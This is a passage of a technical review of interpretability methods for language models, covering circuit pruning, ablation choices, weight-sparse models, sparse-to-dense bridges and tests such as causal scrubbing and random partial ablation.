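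VPD's Δ is also an error term, but in the weights rather than the activations. Any selection of subcomponents, with or without Δ, is a possible setting of the model's weights, so removing some leaves a network with the same architecture. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. Across a range of training objectives, VPD did not always do better, although its results depended less on the choice of objective. VPD's main advantage for pruning is therefore that it keeps the original architecture, not that it explains more of the model.

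### Neurons need no error term

The simplest way to avoid an error term is to use the model's own neurons, which reproduce the layer exactly. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in ordinary models had looked large partly because of how people searched for them. Many researchers had given up on neurons because they expected these circuits to be far too large.

One change was to study individual neurons inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's outputs, which earlier comparisons had used. A single neuron is a natural unit because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, before the next matrix mixes them. The other change was a better way to score neurons. To find a circuit for verb agreement, a program compares pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by the gradient to estimate how much that neuron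 affects the model's preference for "are" over "is". If the activation differs by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the neuron scores 0.6. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

Gradients are unreliable in deep networks because they change as the activations change. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages them over several steps between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues used ten steps but preferred RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given prompt. They used this simplification only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuit in the original model. With RelP, neuron circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small as SAE circuits with the same scores.

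The verb agreement result is about coverage. Arora and colleagues come closer to understanding on a second task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer.

Both circuits still cover only tasks that somebody chose. They leave out anything else the same neurons do and any behaviour that nobody thought to write a task for.

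### Explaining a weight on all kinds of text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim start from the weight instead of the task, so their method can describe weights that belong to no known circuit. Each description has to hold over the whole range of text the model was trained on. A language model writes the descriptions as short functions. For each weight, it is given the eight tokens on either side of each affected position and proposes 100 functions, and the program keeps the best.

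With 100 attempts, one function may well fit by luck. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights whose chosen function passed on the text it came from, on one fresh sample, and on ten fresh samples with a stricter reliability requirement.

| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
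| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the apparent success in the dense models was due to chance. Pythia's success rate fell to a thirtieth of its starting value, while the sparse code model's fell to two fifths. The two story models have the same architecture, and the sparse one's advantage over the dense one grew from less than twofold on one fresh sample to more than sixfold on ten.

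The choice of column also explains why reported figures differ. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives 17 to 35 per cent for two sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for two dense ones. These figures match the rates for one fresh sample. The stricter rates are a better guide for deciding which weights to keep, because a description that fails on the next sample of text can't show that a weight is safe.

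Counting weights equally makes the sparse models look slightly worse than they are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably describe about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 nats. When removing a weight changes the loss by less than a millionth of a nat, the effect is too small to distinguish from noise, and a function can pass by accident.

Adding up these effects would give the wrong explained share wherever one weight can take over from another. A proper measurement would switch on each explained weight only where it matters according to its function, remove all the other weights, and measure the loss of the remaining model. The published tests change one weight at a time, so the explained share of the whole model is still unknown.

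### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues suggest a way to use readable sparse models to study the dense models that people deploy. They train a sparse model connected by bridges to an already trained dense model, with one bridge before each attention layer and one before each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder, which converts them back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest outputs, so a bridge resembles an SAE whose units are the sparse model's residual channels.

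Training combines four losses:

- The sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
- The squared error of each encoder and decoder in predicting the other model's activations, relative to the size of those activations.
- The KL divergence from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one partway through.
- The same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

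The last two are included because a bridge could translate activations accurately on average and still lose a small detail that later layers need. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, which gives 2⁸, or 256, mixtures. They use only the runs that cross between the sparse and dense models once, eight in each direction.

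Gao and colleagues test the connection by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. As an invented example, suppose the channel is 2 when a string opened with a double quote and −2 when it opened with a single quote. Switching from double to single changes the channel by −4. If the bridge's weights for this channel are (0.5, 0, −0.25), the change to the dense model's activations is (−2, 0, 1). Gao and colleagues also multiply the change by a steering strength between 0 and 1 and correct for the different sizes of activations in the two models.

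In their first experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote, and they moved the quote-type channel toward its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a newline. When they moved the channel toward its value for "while True", the dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

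Both results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction in the dense model that has the expected effect. The dense model may still compute the quote type differently, because a direction can influence the output whatever calculation produced it. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They picked each channel by hand from a circuit they had already found, used a dense model with only four layers, and did not measure how much of the dense model the sparse one explains.

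Training compute is another limit, because bridged sparse models are as inefficient to train as other sparse models. Gao and colleagues think covering everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute, so they propose training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusing requests. This would leave most of the frontier model's behavior unexplained, and it would not solve the pruning step. A bridge links activations, not weights, so even with a complete explanation of the sparse model, a developer would not know which of the dense model's weights to remove.

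## Finding a circuit and pruning everything else

For a narrow task, a researcher can prune a network first and explain only the nodes that remain, as Gao and colleagues did for quotation marks and brackets. The same ablation is then used both to select the circuit and to test it, so the search for a small circuit can find one that passes only because the test is weak.

### Learning which nodes to keep

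The search starts from a task and a target loss. Gao and colleagues use a target of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 86 per cent on the right answer. A circuit can meet this target and still do badly on some prompts. For example, one that gives the right token a probability of 0.95 on nine prompts and 0.35 on the tenth has a loss of 0.15, although it probably gets the tenth prompt wrong.

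Each node then gets a mask, m, which is 1 if the node is on and 0 if it is off. The node passes on

m × (its activation) + (1 − m) × (its mean activation over the pretraining data)

so switching it off is the same as mean-ablating it. One mask applies to every prompt and every token position, which means that a node can't belong to the circuit for one prompt and not for another. The program learns the masks as follows:

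1. It gives every node a number between −1 and 1. The node is on if the number is positive. The numbers start slightly above zero, so nearly all nodes are on.
2. It runs the model on 64 pairs of prompts and calculates the task loss plus a small coefficient times the number of nodes that are on.
3. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to reduce this total.
4. After training, it looks for the number of nodes at which the task loss just reaches 0.15, by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers.
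5. It refits the scale and shift of the model's final logits.

The coefficient in the second step works like λ in a training penalty, and Gao and colleagues start tuning it at 0.0001. An on/off switch, like an L0 penalty, gives no gradient, so in the third step the program treats the switch as a smooth S-shaped curve when it calculates gradients. A node that is off still receives a gradient this way, so it can turn back on later.

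This worked much better than ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task loss, which gave far larger circuits at every target loss. Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, but could not beat their own method.

The refit in the last step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it can make a failing circuit pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pruned model gives the right token a logit only 0.5 higher than the wrong one on every prompt. The right token then has a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying all the logits by 4 widens the gap to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, enough to pass. A shift that treats the two answers differently could also help a circuit pass if it always favours one of them. The reported loss therefore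 reflects both the circuit and the refit. Gao and colleagues added the refit because pruned models were often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

They also retune the settings for each combination of model and task, using 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, or 256 runs per circuit. The tuning is necessary, since the early rounds usually give poor results and the later ones are much better. But it also means that the final circuit was selected from many candidates based only on size and task loss.

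Circuit size also depends on the coefficient in step 2. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image-recognition transformers, reports that circuits in an unpruned model shrank from 20.6 to 7.5 per cent of the nodes when the coefficient grew fourfold. Fixing the target loss, as in step 4, makes circuit sizes easier to compare, but the size found at that loss isn't necessarily the true size of the mechanism.

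Gao and colleagues mask nodes because it is computationally simple, but they say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, treats the choice of edges as a similar optimisation problem. The learned node masks tend to leave in a few nodes that hardly affect the loss, which someone then has to remove by hand to get a clean circuit.

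### Cutting the circuit out

The network might not use a circuit even if that circuit can perform the task on its own, so Gao and colleagues also test the network with only the circuit ablated. The task loss rises sharply, and slightly more for larger circuits.

A large drop means little without a comparison, since cutting any part of a network may do damage. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that each behaviour depends on fewer edges. On a task where the model has to pick the right name, cutting all the circuit's edges reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets. These comparisons show that the chosen edges differ from random ones, but they are easy to pass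 because a few random edges will rarely contribute to a particular task.

The necessity test catches some circuits that look good on sufficiency alone. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how Llama models handle languages with little training data, zero-ablated all but a chosen set of attention heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping only a comparison set of heads preserved more accuracy for several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit, but removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that the model has spare copies of what the comparison heads do, or that the ablation had silenced other heads that were interfering. In the second case, a high score for the kept heads partly measures how harmful the removed heads were.

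### The choices inside an ablation

"Ablate everything outside the circuit" still leaves a lot undecided. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, sparse features |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
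| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another input, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit doesn't mention |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt |
| What to ablate | The circuit, or everything else |

They compared seven earlier projects, and no two had made the same six choices.

Replacing a node changes what every later part of the network receives from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one later part receives, so testing edges can separate two uses of the same node. Testing whole paths is even more precise, but it is usually impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

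The direction of patching matters. If a researcher runs the network on an altered prompt and restores the original activations inside the circuit, the restored signal can leak through edges outside the circuit. Running the original prompt and replacing all the edges outside the circuit prevents this.

The value that replaces a node's activation determines what information the ablation removes. Zero is an arbitrary value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes when it repeats its main experiments with means instead. Using a mean or a value from another input removes whatever varies between the inputs and keeps whatever they share. So if every prompt in the dataset should be completed with a name, the ablated nodes can still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit doesn't have to compute that part of the task.

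Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for finding only how the model picks between names. A commenter on the LessWrong post about this work, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would also remove the "a name comes next" signal, so "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is given. This point was accepted in the reply. Gao and colleagues, for example, average over all their pretraining data, so their circuits have to supply much of what the task prompts have in common. That is a harder requirement than "mean ablation" would imply in many other papers.

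The ablation methods also differ in whether they can be used in a deployed network. Zero ablation can, because it is equivalent to deleting the node. Mean ablation can too, because the node's constant activation can be replaced by a constant added to the next layer. Resample ablation works only as a test, because a deployed network has no second input to take activations from.

### One circuit with many scores

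Miller and colleagues tried these options on the best-known circuit in a language model. It handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand, then mean-ablated the other nodes at the token positions outside the circuit. The model kept 87 per cent of its preference for "Mary" over "John".

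Small changes to the test changed that number a lot. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling from prompts with three different names gave lower scores than averaging over them, and ablating every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave more than 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did, and others gave less than zero. The test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, which ablates edges at specific positions, gave a median well over 100 per cent. With a different test, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

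The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. If the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 per cent. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 150, which average 112.5. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so they ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for worst cases and found that this circuit's output differs from the full model's even on harmless inputs from its own task.

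Two other circuits were also sensitive to the ablation method. One, which completes the documentation of a Python function, did much better under edge ablation with means than with resampling. The other, which recalls the sport a famous athlete plays, got no answers right under resampling. The replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, so they not only removed information but also pushed the model toward a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original finding, which was only meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, but it shows how misleading a score can be when a test requires more than the circuit was meant to do.

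The correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until somebody specifies the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program. One of them outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An edge in this model carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resampling from another input preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out. Earlier work had graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although they searched by resampling or an approximation to it, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to ablate edges and graded them against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

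Later results mostly agree. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When the test used mean activations instead, some of the circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00, including one in a 3-billion-parameter model, though the circuit in a 1-billion-parameter model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under a different replacement rule generally kept most of the network, which suggests that the choice of rule matters more when more of the network is ablated. If so, it matters a great deal for the full proposal, which might ablate most of a large model.

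But not every method is this sensitive to the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find attention heads that take over when others fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 depending on the replacement value, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for all four replacement values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement value. This precaution takes little effort and is a sensible default for anyone reporting a pruned circuit.

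Another response is to choose the replacement by optimisation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This produces smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier methods, which is clearly useful for deployment. It is less clearly an advantage for judging faithfulness, because each fitted constant can make a circuit perform well for reasons unrelated to the original network.

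### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues say their test falls short of causal scrubbing, the standard they would like to meet, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing requires that any two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. Their circuits do not consistently meet the first requirement, partly because many nodes carry information in exactly how strongly they activate. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second requirement. If a node is −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the rest, mean ablation holds it at 0, while the stricter test sets it to −1 or 1. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

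Chan and colleagues had three objections to mean ablation, and Gao and colleagues answer each. The first is that averages can put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes it leaves out, and that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. The second is that mean ablation affects performance unpredictably. They think this would add noise and make circuits look worse on average, so it is unlikely to exaggerate how interpretable a model is. The third is that averaging can remove variation the model relies on. They say the necessity test reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

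They also argue that the obvious alternative, activation patching, can leave out nodes the model needs. Activation patching is a form of resample ablation that replaces a node's activation with its activation on a paired prompt. In the task of tracking whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The nodes that copy the name have the same activations on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and the search drops them, even though the model couldn't do the task without them. Replacing activations with their mean over pretraining data removes the name, so the search has to keep those nodes. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the circuits were unsatisfying to look at.

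The argument about pairs is convincing. The reply to the first objection has a weak point, because "more often than it helps" describes a typical set of ablated nodes, which pruning doesn't choose. Gradient descent searches an enormous number of combinations for the few that do best, so it may well find an unnatural state that helps in only one combination in a million. Experiments could test whether this happens in practice.

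### A replication that found the wrong circuits

Jacob Drori ran such experiments on Anthropic's fellowship programme and published them on LessWrong on 9 February 2026 as *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, following the original recipe closely, and pruned them on three tasks in plain English. The important difference is that he used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found the opposite.

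The simplest task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she", which takes about ten nodes. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on stories is unlikely to contain a mechanism for this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, well under the usual target. This circuit is about three times the size of the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but without that comparison it would have looked like a success.

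The model has to distinguish male names from female ones for ordinary reasons, so the nonsense circuit could reuse that part and needed only a new link to the wrong words. This makes the result a bit less strange, but also more relevant, because a partly genuine circuit is harder to recognise as wrong.

In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task includes nodes from this head but none of its query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. With invented numbers, if the value is 1 at the name and 0 at seven other tokens, the original head might give the name 0.9 of its attention and output 0.9, while the pruned head would output 1/8, or 0.125, a weaker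 signal with the same sign. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though finding it is most of what the original head does.

Other nodes changed their roles. Drori describes three:

- One is positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- One shows the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence in the pruned model, and acts on the choice of pronoun. In the original, its activation there doesn't depend on that name.
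- One separates questions from statements in the pruned model. In the original, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which of the two it was.

The first is the mildest, because the node's activation is higher for male names in both models and differs mainly by a constant. A constant shift can't explain the other two. A node's activation depends on everything that feeds into it, and pruning has removed nearly all of that, so the same weights now compute something else.

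The most telling experiment uses sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders. Two rules fit these prompts equally well:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
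| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The original model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which is what the second rule predicts. The same procedure on the same model produced circuits whose predictions disagree completely on sentences only slightly different from the ones used to find them.

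The model may contain both rules, with the first normally determining the output, in which case pruning didn't create the second. The lower score on same-gender prompts would fit with that. A circuit made of only the second rule would still be a bad description of the model. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably have prevented this particular mistake, but someone would need to have already thought of the second rule to know to add them.

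Drori also checked circuits by ranking all the nodes in the model by how much the task loss rises when each is ablated, then counting how many of the top 20 or so each circuit contained. Every circuit he checked scored poorly. He gives this result little weight because the missing nodes often had activations that nobody could interpret, and he suspects that they only keep other activations in their usual range. If so, a faithful circuit might need many such nodes, and the smallest circuit would almost never be the most faithful.

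### How a small signal becomes a large one

Layer normalisation, which restored weak features in the SoLU models, may also explain how a few nodes can perform so well. Pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, and the last normalisation before the logits scales up what remains.

Suppose 30 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total of 3, and the rest of the stream has size 10 in other directions. The total size is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4, so after normalisation to size 1 the useful part is 3 / 10.4, or 0.29. Pruning keeps three of the 30 nodes and a tenth of everything else:

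| | Useful part | Everything else | After normalisation | With the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pruned model | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.029 |

The pruned model favours the right word as strongly as before, with a tenth of the nodes that produced this preference. The last column shows the remedy Drori tried. He ran the original model first, recorded the number that normalisation divides by, and used the same number in the pruned model. He calls this "morally correct", and as expected, the circuits were much larger for a given loss.

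Freezing the normalisation scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the larger model, which has 3,072 residual channels, the circuits did better on same-gender prompts than before. In the smaller model, which has 1,024, they did worse, which surprised Drori. He warns that all 100 runs for a model shared the settings from one round of tuning, so lucky or unlucky settings could have affected every run. The experiment confirms that normalisation helps small circuits score well, but it does not show how much of the unfaithfulness normalisation causes. The refitted logit scale in the original procedure can also enlarge a weak signal in much the same way, and freezing the normalisation would not prevent that.

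### How far the criticism reaches

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. He wants a better measure of faithfulness, a pruning method that optimises for it, and then a new test of whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. This is uncertain because the published 16-fold advantage comes from counting edges in circuits that the criticised method selected.

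The results also don't show that the circuits for quotation marks and brackets are wrong. Gao and colleagues found those in deeper models, using mean ablation, and checked them by hand in ways that go beyond task loss, such as predicting errors in the unpruned model. The other circuits in their study count toward the averages but weren't examined as closely, so there is less evidence that they are right. Drori thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have given him more faithful circuits too, but the one for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had about 100 nodes, which is a lot to explain for such a simple behaviour.

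He expects attribution graphs, which trace an output back through sparse features, to be more faithful because people prune them without directly optimising the final loss. He may be right about this failure, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different one in the tools used to build such graphs. In a small logical model with a known mechanism, the transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, so the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

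### What a change of role means for each use of pruning

A change of role is a manageable problem for a developer who deploys the pruned network, because the explanation only has to describe that network. If a node now separates questions from statements, the developer can describe it that way, whatever it did before. In the three-step proposal, though, researchers write their explanations before pruning, by studying nodes in the whole network. Those explanations can become false when the surrounding nodes are removed, even if the output stays the same, so researchers have to check every retained node again afterwards. The experiment with two names also shows that the pruned network may handle unfamiliar inputs much worse than the original did, so it needs its own tests on inputs that weren't used in the pruning.

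The consequences are more serious if the developer deploys the whole network and treats the pruned copy as evidence about it. The pruned copy is good evidence only if the explained parts do the same work in both networks. If a node has changed its role, unchanged behaviour shows that the explained parts can do the task in a second way, but not how the deployed network does it or what the removed part contributed. In the pronoun example, the removed part contained the query and key channels that find the name, and a developer who relied on the task loss would have classed them as unimportant.

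A researcher can easily detect some of these changes by running both networks on the same inputs and comparing the activations of each retained node and the attention pattern of each retained head. This comparison would reveal all three altered nodes and the missing attention pattern. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because it covers only the inputs tested and one choice of what to remove.

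## Removing the remainder in many combinations

Most pruning tests remove the whole remainder at once, which can hide parts that matter. Suppose the explained part of a network adds 5 to an output, one unexplained part adds 3 and another subtracts 3. The output is 5 + 3 − 3 = 5. Removing both unexplained parts leaves the output at 5, so a researcher may conclude that they do nothing, but removing only one changes it to 2 or 8.

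Backup parts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a main part normally produces 5, and a backup makes up any shortfall from 5, so it usually adds nothing. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 5, but removing both brings it down to 0.

| What the researcher removes | Cancelling parts | Main part and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Only the part that adds 3, or only the main part | 2 | 5 |
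| Only the part that subtracts 3, or only the backup | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

Removing everything at once therefore misses parts whose effects cancel out, and removing parts one at a time misses parts that back each other up. Researchers call it self-repair when a backup compensates for a removed part, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for attention heads that do this. Normalisation can produce a milder form of self-repair without a dedicated backup, by scaling up the signal that remains after an ablation.

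Removing only one of two cancelling parts is a useful test, even though a developer who deploys the pruned network will remove both, because the parts may cancel only on the test inputs. Suppose the part that adds 3 responds to question marks, and the part that subtracts 3 responds to words such as "why" and "how". In the test text these nearly always appear together. "You're coming?" activates only the part that adds 3, so the whole network outputs 8 and the pruned one outputs 5. Removing the part that subtracts 3 on an ordinary question also gives 8, so a researcher can discover the difference without finding the unusual sentence. No combination of removals will show what a part does if it is inactive on every test input, as T in the toy network is on ordinary inputs.

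### The stricter demand

Bushnaq and colleagues require that, on any given input, every subset of a network's parts that contains the important ones reproduces the original output. If only the explained part counts as important in the cancellation example, four subsets contain it, and the two that include just one of the cancelling parts fail. The researcher then has to count the cancelling parts as important too, and explain them.

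Meeting this demand would also let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into one smaller network. Suppose the parts in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and the parts in S₂ explain the output on x₂. A pruned network that handles both inputs must keep both sets. Removing everything outside S₁ shows only that S₁ works alone on x₁, and adding the parts in S₂ might spoil the result. If every subset containing S₁ works, then the combined set works as well:

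f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

Here f(x | S) is the network's output on x when it keeps only the parts in S. The same reasoning applies to x₂ and, in principle, to every other explained input. Without this property, a developer could have a good explanation of each input but be unable to build a single pruned network from those explanations.

Removing the remainder in many combinations doesn't always identify the mechanism the network normally uses. In the backup example, an explanation that keeps only the main part passes, since the output is 5 with or without the backup. An explanation that keeps only the backup also passes, because the backup supplies 5 when the main part is removed and nothing otherwise. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to check which part is active in the unmodified network.

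A remainder with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so nobody can test them all when n is large. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 9,800 of the live subcomponents are unimportant at a typical token, so the number of subsets has about 2,940 digits, without counting partial removals. Researchers therefore test a small selection, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

### Swapping activations between equivalent inputs

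Causal scrubbing, the standard that Gao and colleagues would like their circuits to meet, replaces activations instead of deleting them. It needs an explanation precise enough to specify which activations should be interchangeable. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers as input. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Part C and the third number don't matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on either input should work equally well on the other. C's activation could come from any input.

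The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows:

1. It picks a reference input at random and starts at the network's output.
2. For each important part that feeds the current one, it picks a random input on which the explanation gives that part the same value as on the reference input.
3. It repeats this for the parts that feed those parts, picking new inputs each time, until it reaches the network's input.
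4. For parts that the explanation calls unimportant, it uses their activations on a random input. All the unimportant parts that feed the same node share one such input.
5. It averages the altered network's performance over many runs and compares the average with the original network's.

If the explanation is accurate, performance should stay about the same. A researcher can start with a vague explanation and make it more specific as long as it keeps passing the test. Redwood Research first claimed that three attention heads carry all the important information to the output of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It then specified which token position two of those heads depend on and what information they get from it.

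Redwood Research prefers swapping activations between inputs over zero or mean ablation because swapping directly tests what researchers usually claim about an unimportant part, that it carries no information about the current input that the task needs. An activation from another input stays within the part's usual range of values but has no connection to the current input. Researchers rarely make the stronger claim that the network never uses the part's output. If that were true, they could replace the output with enormous numbers and nothing would change.

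Pruning depends on the stronger claim that the network works without the part. Suppose a part always outputs 3 and later layers rely on it. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, but deleting it lowers the total by 3. Causal scrubbing also fails to detect the cancelling parts. If they are always 3 and −3, swapping leaves them unchanged. If they vary with the input but stay opposite, and both feed the same node, the algorithm takes both values from the same input, so they still cancel. An explanation can therefore pass causal scrubbing even though removing a part classified as unimportant would change the output.

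Causal scrubbing also tests only whether the explanation groups inputs the same way the network's parts do. Redwood Research thinks this is enough for a meaningful test but not to rule out every wrong explanation.

### Removing random amounts

Random partial ablation does test removal. For each subcomponent at each token, VPD sets

multiplier = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the subcomponent's importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If both cancelling parts have an importance of 0, the output becomes 5 + 3r₁ − 3r₂. With r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.2, for example, it is 7.1. The average error is 1 and the largest possible error is 3, whereas removing both parts completely gives no error at all.

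Bushnaq and colleagues also vary how much of the model they ablate. At each token, they pick a random number of weight matrices, from one to 24, apply the random multipliers to those, and leave the rest intact. This covers removals confined to one matrix and others spread across the whole model.

Random removal is good at finding faults that involve few parts. If each part is kept or removed with equal probability, half of all combinations remove exactly one part of a given cancelling pair, so the chance that ten random combinations all fail to do this is about 0.1 per cent. A quarter of combinations remove both a main part and its backup, and the chance that ten all fail to do this is about 6 per cent. But a fault that appears only when 20 parts follow one exact pattern of kept and removed will occur in about one in a million combinations.

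Bushnaq and colleagues found such faults in decompositions trained with only random removals. An adversarial search could find combinations of unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random. Adding an adversary to the training helped most where r was small and so little of each unimportant subcomponent remained. This makes sense because random values of r leave half of each one in place on average and almost never come close to removing them all. Pruning does remove them all, so the ordinary test of full removal is still needed alongside random partial ablation.

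Removing the whole remainder at once is an even worse test on its own if the decomposition was trained to pass it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily get almost perfect predictions from the important subcomponents alone by adding this test to the training objective. They leave it out because a decomposition trained on the test can pass it without capturing more of the original computation.

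A fixed test can overstate how well transcoders imitate the layers they replace. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to replace all four MLP layers together, so each one read activations that earlier ones had already altered. The best of these raised the loss by only 0.32 nats. When they received the original model's activations instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2 nats, because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors as well as to imitate the layers. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in both tests and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time.

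### Searching for the most damaging removal

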